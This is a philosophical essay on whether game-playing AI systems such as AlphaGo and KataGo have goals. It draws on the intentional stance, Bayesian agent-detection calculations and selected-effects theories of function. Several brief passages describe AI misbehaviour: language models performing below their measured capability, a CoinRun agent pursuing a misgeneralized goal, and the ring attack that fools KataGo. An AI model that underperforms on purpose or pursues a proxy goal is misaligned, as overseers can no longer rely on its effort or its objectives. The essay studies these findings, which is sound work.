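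In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) finds this condition somewhat obscure and thinks that the whole approach has arguably failed. He thinks no version of it can do all three of the things it needs to do, which are to exclude the marble, pick out a single goal, and deal with goals that don't exist. For example, a salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after that stream has dried up. The salmon can't be correcting its course by a signal from the stream, so feedback from the goal can't be what makes it the salmon's goal. The game AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol raises the same difficulty, since there was no win to guide its moves.

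Okasha adds that people don't always behave in the required way. Someone who fails to get what she wants may try another route, but she may also give up or start wanting something else, and we still say that she had a goal. He concludes that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, it is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to cause the process. If they share no such feature, he thinks we should accept that we project goals onto nature.

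The jumping spider *Portia* shows why Okasha distrusts behaviour as a guide. It scans the terrain and then takes a detour to its prey, losing sight of it on the way, which looks like planning. Experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by following a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines it sees. Okasha thinks that explaining this through beliefs and desires would hinder our understanding of the spider. A defender of the behavioural view could reply that the rule explains *how* the spider pursues its prey, not that it has no goal. This reply is reasonable as long as the spider also reaches its prey in surroundings where following the rule alone would mislead it. If it fails there, the goal is a good description of its behaviour only in its usual surroundings.

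### The intentional stance

Dennett's version of the view identifies goal-directed behaviour by which way of predicting a thing works, rather than by the shape of the behaviour. From the *physical stance*, we predict a thing from its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. For Dennett, anything we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question of whether it *really* has them.

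Dennett introduced the idea in 1971 with a chess computer. Hardly anyone playing against a good one could predict its moves from its circuits, and even its programmers would struggle to predict them from its program. It is more practical to look for the best move and expect the computer to play it. For a thermostat, the rule "if it is colder than the setting, turn on the heating" is as short as saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is too cold, and it predicts the thermostat's behaviour just as well.

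Lee Sedol had to take this stance in the match. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that Lee could predict AlphaGo's moves only by asking what a rational opponent trying to win would do. Bridewell also thinks that nothing in AlphaGo corresponds structurally to beliefs or desires. That seems too strong, since AlphaGo stores an estimate of who is winning, revises it as it searches, and chooses its move accordingly, which is at least part of what a belief does. But the stance's success doesn't depend on whether AlphaGo contains such structures.

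The stance often predicts the end of a game better than the next move. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasised this during the match. He recalled that early chess programs had something like personalities, such as a tendency to move the queen too much, but such descriptions stopped helping as programs improved. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, imagines a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that will lead to a win. A human master should guess the same next move for the time machine as for a modern chess program, because her best explanation of the program's choice is that it leads to a win. She can be nearly certain who will win, but she can't name the move with confidence, because if she could, she would play as well as the program.

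Yudkowsky wrote this after AlphaGo's second win. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a warning that the loss had at least partly invalidated his argument, though he thought the point held for chess. The ring attack on KataGo limits the argument further. Someone who expects KataGo to play whatever leads to a win will be wrong in game after game against that attack. She can keep the intentional stance by supposing that KataGo wrongly believes its ring is safe. But she would have no reason to expect this belief until she learned about the fault, because a rational player in KataGo's situation ought to see the danger.

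### What makes a pattern real

In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to answer the objection that goals are only useful fictions if all that matters is whether a description helps us to predict. He did so by saying what it takes for a pattern to exist. Listing the dots in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture is a row of alternating black and white squares with nine stray dots, we can state the rule in a few words and then list the exceptions. Each exception takes 10 bits to locate, so the list takes 90 bits. On Dennett's account, the pattern is real because a description exists that is much shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. If we flip half of the dots at random, listing the exceptions no longer saves any bits, so the pattern is gone.

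Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, so anyone patient enough can predict everything on the grid. It is possible to build a working computer out of these cells and make it play chess. An observer who knew this could predict much of what the cells will do by thinking about chess, at the risk of an occasional mistake. Someone who saw only flickering cells might predict every one correctly from the rule, but would miss something about the grid that the other observer had noticed.

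So the observer chooses the stance, but not whether it saves her any work. Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, make different mistakes in predicting it, and do equally well overall. He thought that no deeper fact would then settle which of them had found the system's real beliefs and desires.

### Agents and devices

Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Sussex turned this idea into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A *device* is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually does whatever serves it best. Before watching the system, the observer gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives

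P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the devices.

Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo's policy network as one of their informal examples. They think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards it, because the goal of winning at Go is very simple to state, while describing the network as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. They think this even though the network, used without the search, only reacts to the current position and so might seem to be the perfect device. A stone that falls in a curve is the opposite case, because Newton's laws explain the curve and a supposed desire to reach the ground doesn't.

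They tested the method in a simulated maze in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. The maze has four balloons of different colours, each a possible goal. An agent picks a best move towards its balloon with some fixed reliability, and the observer doesn't know at first how high that reliability is. A device sees only what is in the cell ahead and remembers only its last move. There are six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, so a device can meet 24 contexts, and it has its own habits in each.

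Suppose that the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon and a poor one towards the others. If we average over all reliabilities from 0 to 1, an agent heading for red makes ten best moves in a row with probability 1/11. Red is one of four goals, so M_g is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. For a device, the formula for each context is

3! · (the factorials of the four action counts, multiplied together) / (n + 3)!

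where n is the number of times the context has occurred. If each of the ten moves takes place in a new context, each contributes 1/4, so M_d is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million, and P(agent) is more than 0.9999. If the triangle repeats one action ten times in the same context, M_d is 3! · 10!/13! = 1/286. P(agent) then falls to

(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

The direction of this change makes sense, since a simple habit can explain ten identical moves. But 0.87 still seems high for something that has only gone straight ahead. The reason is that the average over devices includes many that would have turned, while the agent in this example has only one best move at each step.

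The method gave the following results in the maze. The middle columns show the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of one point changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
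| went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| reached the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| switched from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The poor route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it favours the agent by about 98,000 to one, compared with about 940 to one for the direct trip to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a system with simple habits would be unlikely to get there. The method can therefore detect a goal in clumsy behaviour, where a strict test for the shortest route would miss it.

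For the fifth result, a step was added to the method so that the observer always allowed a small chance, shrinking over time, that the agent would change its goal at the next step. Without this addition, the agent's number was 92.14 and the device explained the trajectory better. The addition partly answers Okasha's point about people who change their minds, provided that they don't do it too often.

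Nobody has done the calculation for AlphaGo, and it would be much harder than for the maze. In the maze, the observer's computer works out the best route to each balloon, and the method doesn't count this work against the agent hypothesis. In Go, the goal takes one line to write down, but no existing computer could derive the best moves from it. "It wants to win" is a very short theory of AlphaGo, but anyone using it to predict AlphaGo's moves would need a strong Go program of their own.

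### Later measures

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2024, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It starts from a goal and considers a range of agents that pursue it, from ones that choose at random to ones that always choose the best action. The measure is how much better the most accurate of these agents predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does. Take a system that chooses among four actions, one of which achieves the goal. If it always chooses that one, each choice scores log 4, or 2 bits. If it does so 70% of the time and chooses each of the others 10% of the time, the score is

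0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 · log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.64 bits

On this measure, a system that chooses at random scores zero, as does any system whose actions make no difference to the goal. The measure doesn't compare the agent with a device, so a simple reflex can score as high as an elaborate plan if both lead to the same actions. In this respect, the measure is closer to the 1943 essay than to the work of Orseau and colleagues.

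In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another criterion, defining agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose DeepMind had changed AlphaGo's scoring rule on the morning of a match so that the player with *less* territory won. AlphaGo's search evaluates positions partly by playing quick simulated games to the end, and the results of those games would have followed the new rule. The value network, which supplies the other part of each evaluation, would still have predicted the winner under the old one. AlphaGo would have adapted only in part, and probably played terribly. It would have needed retraining to adapt fully, so whether it meets the definition depends on whether training counts as part of the system.

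A system may also be able to reach a goal but not make the effort. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tested this in language models with tasks about stacking blocks. They measured how well each model could do the separate parts of a task, such as gathering information and planning, then estimated how well it would do the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Most of the models did worse than the estimate. We can detect such a gap from behaviour alone, but only if we have also watched the system in other situations.

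### Winning, or winning by a lot

Showing that AlphaGo behaves as if it had a goal does not establish which goal it is. Two obvious candidates are winning and winning by as many points as possible. Most good moves serve both, so they don't help us distinguish between them. We can learn more from positions where AlphaGo is ahead and can choose between a safe move that gives up points and a riskier move that could score more.

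If every loss is by ten stones, the earlier choice between a 90% chance of winning by two stones and an 85% chance of winning by fifty gives an average margin of 0.8 for the safe move and 41 for the risky one. A player who cares only about winning prefers the safe move, and a player who cares about the average margin strongly prefers the risky one. If each kind of player makes its preferred choice nine times out of ten, a single safe move multiplies by nine the odds that the player cares only about winning rather than about the average margin. Five such moves multiply those odds by 59,049.

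AlphaGo played moves that looked slack when it was ahead, and Yudkowsky used them to explain why some professionals had thought the first games were close. People judged the games by territory, while AlphaGo selected moves to make a win by at least half a point as certain as possible. The two goals also favour different moves when a player is behind, because a player who cares only about winning has no reason to limit the margin of defeat. This may explain AlphaGo's strange moves late in the game it lost. However, Yudkowsky also raised the possibility that the other games looked close because of a quirk in the search algorithm.

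AlphaGo's reward ignored the margin of victory, which explains why it preferred a more certain win to a larger one. But an observer who knew nothing about the reward could have discovered this preference from the moves. That supports the behavioural view, because attributing a goal to a system is more than a flattering description when it correctly predicts behaviour that a different goal would not.

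### Triangles with feelings, and a very large table

People see goals almost everywhere, which is a reason to distrust their judgement that something has one. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. All but one of the students described the shapes as living beings, usually people. In their descriptions, the large triangle was a bully and the other shapes were trying to get away from him. Okasha takes this readiness to see purposes as one reason to suspect that philosophers have grouped very different processes together just because they all seem purposeful to us.

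But the intentional stance has to help us predict behaviour, as well as strike us as natural. If we put an obstacle in the large triangle's path, the triangle won't go around it, because the film will continue as before. The students' descriptions fit what they had seen but would fail as soon as someone interfered. The goals they noticed belonged to Heider and Simmel, who could have moved the triangle around an obstacle. Dennett made a similar point about a lectern. We could say that it wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there, but this adds nothing to what we could predict anyway.

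Ned Block's objection is harder to answer, because in his example the predictions never fail. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of all sensible conversations up to a certain length. He thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. A similar table for Go would list AlphaGo's move for every position. Nobody could build it, because there are about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. But it would make the same safe moves when ahead and win as often as AlphaGo. On the behavioural view it would therefore have the same goal, even though it would never compare one move with another.

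Some defenders accept this and say that the example only seems absurd because we picture a small table. They can add that something must have filled in the entries, and that this would have taken all the work that AlphaGo does. But that seems to place the goal in whatever made the table. Another reply is that a system's behaviour includes what it would do if we changed the rules or damaged it. Changing part of AlphaGo's calculations would alter many of its moves in related ways, while deleting a table entry would alter only one. This distinguishes the two, but anyone who uses it is now considering how the behaviour is produced, which the view was supposed to make unnecessary.

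Block aimed his example at intelligence, and having a goal may well require less than that. The table is still a problem for the behavioural view, though how serious a problem depends on how much we trust our judgment about an object so unlike anything we have met.

### How much depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and it depends partly on how many goals the observer considers. In the worked example with ten identical moves, P(agent) was 0.87 for an observer who considered four goals. An observer who considered a thousand goals, all equally likely at first, would get 0.025 from the same moves. The difference shrinks with more evidence. After 75 such moves, the second observer would think an agent and a device about equally likely.

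The verdict also depends on which goals the observer lists. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might describe the triangle that turns at walls as wanting to avoid them. Their method couldn't test for this goal, because the only goals on its list were the four balloons. A verdict of "device" means that none of the listed goals explains the behaviour well.

The distinction between agents and devices faces a deeper problem when an observer has unlimited computing power and can consider every possible program as a device. One of those programs contains a goal and a procedure for working out how to achieve it. She can therefore describe anything she calls an agent as a device too, by adding a procedure of fixed length. However long she watches, the agent description's advantage over the device description can never exceed that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also giving less weight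 to programs that take longer to run. The contrast between agents and devices is therefore sharpest for observers who, like us, have limited computing power.

In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jbkjr (2021) accepts that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system such as AlphaGo is an agent. Dennett was more moderate and thought that anyone who ignored the intentional stance would miss something real. Similarly, whether a suitcase is too heavy to carry depends on the person, but for a given person it isn't a matter of opinion.

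In the comments on that post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked why a pattern should continue to hold in circumstances no one has observed. We may have predicted a system's behaviour from its supposed goal so far, but that alone is no reason to expect that we always will. The post's author replied that a good model of the system should also work in new situations, and that building one would require assumptions about what produces the behaviour. Shah agreed. This reply concedes a lot, because it makes the inside of the system evidence about its goals. But a goal could still consist in the pattern, even if we need to look inside the system to find out how far the pattern extends.

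### Goals that fit equally well

Biologists have long had to choose between goals that fit the same behaviour. Tiny freshwater animals in the plankton move up and down as the light changes over the day. They could be seeking a constant level of light, or something that normally goes with it, such as safety from predators. When experimenters separate the two with artificial lamps, the animals follow the light. The behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators, so its function can differ from its goal, as Okasha notes.

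The cuckoo chick seems to be a similar case. Its behaviour fits the goal of a nest without other eggs, and the extra food is the rationale. If we gave the chick all the food it could eat, it would probably still push the eggs out. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson used a test of this kind on rats that had learned to press a lever for food. If a rat still presses the lever after coming to dislike the food, he counts the pressing as a habit. If it stops, it was pressing to get the food. Rats can pass this test. The plover's broken-wing display falls somewhere between these cases. Carolyn Ristau found that piping plovers adjust the display closely to the intruder's position and movement, and argued that they want to lead the intruder away from their young.

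Tests like these narrow down the possible purposes, but rarely to one. AlphaGo's safe moves are evidence against the goal of winning by a lot. They don't show whether its goal is to win or to reach positions that the value network rates highly, because in ordinary games both goals nearly always lead to the same move. The two goals do lead to different moves in the ring positions, where KataGo steers towards positions that it rates highly and loses. But one can describe this as pursuing a high rating, or as pursuing a win while misjudging which positions are winning, and both descriptions predict the same moves.

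We have the same choice with people. A man walking confidently away from the station may want to reach it and be mistaken about where it is, or he may want to go somewhere else. We can usually ask him, or show him a map and watch what he does. We can't do either with KataGo in the middle of a game. Dennett would say that if no further test could tell two descriptions apart, there is no fact about which is correct. Those who think there must be one need to find it outside the behaviour, for instance in what training rewarded.

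## Purpose as a result of selection or learning

KataGo's moves don't show whether it is pursuing a win and misjudging its rings of stones, or only pursuing positions that its network rates highly. Its history might, because the results of its earlier games shaped how it plays. Philosophers of biology often explain an organ's function by its history too. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function and the sound is a side effect. If training can give AlphaGo's moves a purpose as natural selection gave hearts a function, then that purpose is a fact about AlphaGo's past, whether or not anyone finds the intentional stance useful.

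### Wright's formula and the gas leak

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a result of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Wright meant his account to cover tools as well as organs. A corkscrew is in the drawer because it pulls corks, and animals have hearts because hearts pump blood.

In 1976, Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula in which a hose leaks gas that poisons everyone who comes to repair it. The poisoning is a result of the leak, and the leak is still there because of the poisoning, so by the formula the leak has the function of poisoning people. Wright later conceded a similar counterexample, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. Wright then required the result to be a benefit of some kind.

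Godfrey-Smith explains that Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids such cases by restricting which things can have functions. Roughly, a thing has a function only if it descends from earlier things of the same kind that left copies because of something they did. Hearts meet this condition, but the leak doesn't, because it isn't a copy of earlier leaks that poisoned people.

These accounts, known as selected-effects theories, also explain how something can fail at what it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that can't secrete the hormone melatonin. Secreting it is still the gland's function, because earlier glands helped their owners by doing so. Feedback theories had trouble with the game AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol, since there was no win to guide its play. On a selected-effects theory, winning can still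 be AlphaGo's purpose in that game because of its many earlier wins.

### Why count learning?

AlphaGo has no biological ancestors, so the theory applies to it only if learning can also confer functions. Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, argues that it can. A child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. The smiles explain why the child now claps, whether or not evolution favoured clapping, so making the parent smile is a function of the clapping. The effects need not help survival and may even harm it. A rat that learns to press a lever because doing so stimulates the reward centres of its brain acquires a new function, though the pressing does nothing to keep the rat alive.

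Shea groups learning with evolution because both help to produce reliable behaviour. People who put on goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to the left miss at first when they try to touch a target. Over several attempts, feedback adjusts their reaching until they hit it again. Past successes therefore explain both why they reach as they do and why they rarely miss. Shea calls an outcome a *task function* of a system if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and if the outcome either has a suitable history or is what someone designed the system to produce. A suitable history can consist of natural selection, learning from feedback or, for organisms, having helped the organism to stay alive.

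Behaviour shaped by selection or learning usually has many effects, so Shea counts as purposes only those that directly help explain why the behaviour persists. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help explain why it keeps reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly. By this criterion, AlphaGo's purpose in self-play is more plausibly winning than capturing stones, because captures often helped it win but only winning was rewarded.

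### Dretske's bird and Butlin's pandas

A heart has a function without pursuing anything, so a history that gives AlphaGo a function may still not give it a goal. Fred Dretske tried to say what kind of learning turns mere behaviour into action. For an output to count as an action, he required that

1. some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment,
2. the system learns to produce that output when it is in that state, and
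3. it learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at things as it explores and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state because the state correlates with red pellets. On Dretske's account, the state now represents the pellets, and the bird's pecking is an action governed by thought.

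In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) objects that these conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it gave every category a probability, and training then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, the network learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurred. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal and, like the heart, only has a function.

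Butlin thinks Dretske left out what happens after an output. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs change the situation it faces next, and the feedback doesn't include the right answer. To do well, the system has to learn which outputs lead to situations where reward is available. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, gives the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans isn't worthwhile in itself, but it is a step towards drinking the coffee, and a learner has to discover its value from what it leads to.

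The system that learned to play Atari video games, one of Butlin's main examples, passes value backwards in this way. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate towards

R + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that only the last of three actions brings a reward, of 1. With enough practice, the estimates approach 1 for the last action, 0.9 for the one before it and 0.81 for the one before that. The system can therefore come to prefer an action that earns nothing at once.

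Butlin's own criterion, which he calls the *instrumental view*, has two parts. First, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, this process is sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game.

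Butlin also uses this to move from functions to goals. Parts and traits can have functions, but only a whole system interacts with its surroundings over an episode. When a system has learned in the right way, we can explain an output at one point by what such outputs tend to contribute later, and Butlin thinks this amounts to explaining it by a goal of the whole system. He doesn't claim to describe every sort of goal, and his account doesn't cover what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or Dickinson's distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in rats.

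Butlin counts a system as an agent if it learns how its actions change the world and then uses this knowledge to look ahead. A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied doesn't count, because it learns nothing. Nor does one that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. A network trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's choices isn't an agent either, however well it copies them.

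### One game of self-play

AlphaGo's self-play was sensitive to instrumental value in a very crude way. Suppose the network is choosing its 20th move in a game against an earlier version of itself, and gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It picks the 30% move and eventually wins. The reward is +1, so the update makes that move more probable.

To work out by how much, we can simplify and let the update act directly on the scores that the network converts into probabilities. With a step size of 0.1, the score of the chosen move changes by 0.1 · z · (1 − p), and each other move's score changes by −0.1 · z · p, where p is that move's own probability. Each probability is then multiplied by e raised to the change in its score, and all three are rescaled to add up to 100%:

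| Move | Before the game | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| B, the move played | 30% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| C | 20% | 19.7% | 20.2% |

The same update applies to every other move the network made in the game. The calculation uses the positions, the moves and the result, but contains no record of whether or how move 20 helped.

A single result is therefore poor evidence about a move. Suppose B wins 52% of the time and the alternatives 50%. In 100 games with B, the expected result is 52 wins and 48 losses, a surplus of four wins, but luck typically shifts the surplus by about ten in either direction. In 10,000 games, the expected surplus is 400 and luck typically shifts it by only about 100. Hardly any exact position from move 20 would come up that often, even in the roughly 1.3 million games of AlphaGo's self-play. The improvement has to build up across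 many similar positions, which is possible because the same weights handle all of them.

Now suppose that B is good because it stands in the path of a ladder, a diagonal chase across the board that a single distant stone can defeat. The chase might not begin until move 70. Games in which the network has placed such a stone will then end in wins slightly more often, and over time training will lead the network to place more of them. "It breaks the ladder" explains this tendency, because stones in those places would not otherwise have helped the network win. Training can produce the tendency even if neither the network nor the engineers ever represent ladders, and in this way a move can acquire a free-floating rationale. A network may also come to represent ladders, as Leela Zero seems to have done.

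### Does AlphaGo qualify?

Butlin counts a method called Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency. A system that uses it plays many episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and then switches to the actions with the highest average totals. It never has to represent the consequences of its actions, but they still affect what it learns because they affect the reward. The self-play network seems to qualify as an agent for the same reason.

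Butlin doesn't discuss AlphaGo, so the verdicts in the table are an application of his criterion rather than his own.

| Part of AlphaGo | What it learned from | Does it qualify by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network that imitates humans | moves that human players chose | no |
| Policy network retrained by self-play | the results of its own games | yes |
| Value network | positions paired with the results of self-play games | no |
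| Tree search | nothing, since programmers supplied the rules of Go and the search procedure | no |

The imitating network fails because its learning depended only on whether it had matched the human's move. Winning explains its moves to the extent that it explains why the humans played them. The moves can still have functions, though. Shea notes that behaviour people pick up by imitation, without any feedback, may have persisted in their social group because of its effects. Go players have handed down standard corner sequences because they work. When the network copies one, its move arguably inherits the sequence's function.

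The same reasoning applies to Block's enormous table, which was a problem for the behavioural view. If someone filled in the table by copying AlphaGo's moves, the table would win as often as AlphaGo but, on Butlin's account, would have no goal of its own.

The value network resembles AlexNet in that it learned to produce the right answer for each position, and its answers during training had no effect on which position came next. The search resembles a planner that is given a model. Only the self-play network clearly qualifies as having a purpose in this sense, but in the design DeepMind published in 2016, it makes no moves in a real game and was used only to produce the games from which the value network learned.

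But a system can meet a condition that its parts individually fail to meet. The value network estimates what tends to follow from a position, and the search uses those estimates to choose moves that lead to better positions. Together they carry out something much like one round of Monte Carlo control, with a neural network in place of a table of averages. AlphaGo therefore makes many of its moves because of what it learned about the consequences of play, unlike a pure planner, which would choose the same moves whatever had happened in earlier games.

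Someone could object that this treats learning and looking ahead as separate requirements, each met by a different part of the program. Butlin warns against separating them because he wants the learning itself to respond to instrumental value. The objection has some force against the 2016 design, but less against the version that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind later reported that this version's value network learned from fast games that the whole program played against itself, and that the team repeated the procedure several times. The results of the program's own choices changed its later choices, so this version probably qualifies.

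AlphaZero is a clearer case. It has one network for moves and evaluations, which learns entirely from the program's own games. After each game, the network learns to predict the result and to match the moves that the search selected, and the improved network then guides the next search. This is a kind of imitation too, but AlphaZero imitates its own search, which also determines the games it learns from. It still relies on rules that programmers supplied. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches using a model of the game that it learns itself, which brings it closest to the model-based learners that Butlin explicitly counts as agents.

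### A duplicate without a history

Suppose a faulty machine fills a disk with random numbers that happen to match AlphaGo's program and weights exactly. The duplicate would play move 37 in the same position and beat the same opponents. But it has no history of learning, so on these theories it has no goal, and none of its parts has a function.

Donald Davidson invented the human version of this case in 1987. Chance produces a particle-for-particle replica of him, usually called Swampman, who walks and talks exactly as Davidson would. If having thoughts and desires depends on history, Swampman has no thoughts or desires at first. Many people find this very hard to believe. When he fills a glass at the tap, he certainly seems to want water.

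Ordinary copies of AlphaGo don't raise this problem. A copy has its weights because training produced them in the original, so it shares the original's history. This gives the account an advantage over theories that require a system to have practised for itself.

One reply to the Swampman objection is that we are misled by our habit of inferring a history from a complicated arrangement. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old car, except that the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken.

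Another reply is that theories of function don't have to match our intuitions. Millikan observed that many writers were trying to analyse the meaning of phrases such as "in order to", whereas she and others wanted to find out what functions are, as chemists found out what water is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition wouldn't be water, and perhaps Swampman's states only look like desires.

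Shea accepts that such a creature has no functions at first but argues that it would soon begin to acquire them. He imagines two macaques formed by chance. One reaches for grapes, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When they first appear, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. After a while, getting grapes has helped to keep the first one alive and to maintain its way of reaching, so it has begun to acquire functions. Swampman would acquire functions in the same way, but the duplicate of AlphaGo would do so only if someone trained it further, because playing games doesn't change its weights.

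Tying functions to the present could avoid the wait. Cao describes a proposal on which a trait's function is what it is currently under selection pressure to do, and extends the idea to learning. Swampman might then have functions at once, since feedback would immediately begin to shape what he does. The duplicate of AlphaGo would not obviously have them, because it is under no such pressure.

These replies are more convincing about functions than about goals. The storm-made gauge plausibly isn't *for* anything. But Swampman will try another tap if the first one is dry, and his origin seems irrelevant to whether he is trying to get water. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Anyone who finds that incredible can still say that history explains why a behaviour exists, while a system's goals depend on how it works now.

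### Networks that no longer learn

AlphaGo wasn't learning during its match with Lee Sedol. If agency requires the ability to learn, AlphaGo was an agent during training but no longer one when it played him.

Butlin finds this view somewhat attractive, but he prefers to ask how a system's outputs came about. A frozen network's moves still result from what it learned, so they are still actions. On this approach, a network also becomes an agent gradually. At the start of training, its moves are nearly random and learning explains almost nothing about them, but it explains more as training continues.

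When a network has been frozen for ten years, its last period of learning still explains its moves as well as it ever did. Its lack of recent training could be taken to mean that it no longer has purposes, because some philosophers count only recent selection as a source of function. They do so because of cases like the emu, which descends from birds that flew but whose small wings no longer have the function of flight. However, the emu's wings changed after selection for flight had ended, whereas the network's weights have not changed since training.

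### Why learning and not design?

In 1991, Dennett asked Dretske why learning has to establish the connection between an internal state and a behaviour, when evolution or a designer could do the same. If an engineer had typed in AlphaGo's weights one by one, knowing what each would do, the program would play the same moves, and those moves would have the same immediate causes.

The obvious reason for Dretske's requirement is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents. So would the scarlet gilia, a wild flower that changes colour in midsummer and so must contain some state that correlates with the season. Butlin calls this reason simple but unsatisfying. He also suggests that an agent should have some independence from what its designer knew. AlphaGo has this, since its engineers could not have told it to play move 37. Butlin admits that the requirement needs more defence, but he grants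 it to focus on other matters.

Butlin's learning requirement has awkward results for animals. A cuckoo chick keeps pushing eggs out until the nest is empty, but because it doesn't learn to do this, the pushing would not count as an action. A network that had learned to push simulated eggs out of a simulated nest could qualify, and it would be odd if the network had a goal and the chick didn't. Shea avoids this problem by counting evolution, learning and deliberate design as alternative sources of task functions. The hand-typed AlphaGo would then have winning as a task function, but only because its engineer intended it to win. Whether such a purpose belongs to the program is a separate dispute.

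### What did training select for?

Sober's appeal to causes doesn't settle whether a frog's snapping is for catching food or for catching small, dark, moving things, since both properties mattered to its ancestors' success. The answer determines what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it has made a mistake if the brain state that triggers the snap represents food, but was only unlucky if that state represents small, dark, moving things.

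Karen Neander thinks the frog sees something small, dark and moving. Its visual system has never been able to respond to nutritional value as such, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. Millikan looks instead at the systems that use the frog's visual state, which have benefited from it only when there was food. David Papineau agrees with Dennett that there may be no definite answer about what a creature as simple as a frog sees.

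AlphaGo's training raises the same difficulty. Every win in self-play also produced a +1 in the training program, which used this number to change the weights. Haas quotes a standard textbook on reinforcement learning that treats an agent's goals and purposes as nothing more than maximising reward. On that reading, AlphaGo's goal would be the number. Neander's reasoning supports winning as the goal, because the network's inputs describe the board and don't include the reward. As long as winning and the reward always occur together, AlphaGo would play the same way whichever of them is its goal.

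In other systems, two candidate purposes do lead to different behaviour after training. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent was rewarded for collecting it. When the team then put the coin in random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so it hadn't simply broken down in an unfamiliar situation.

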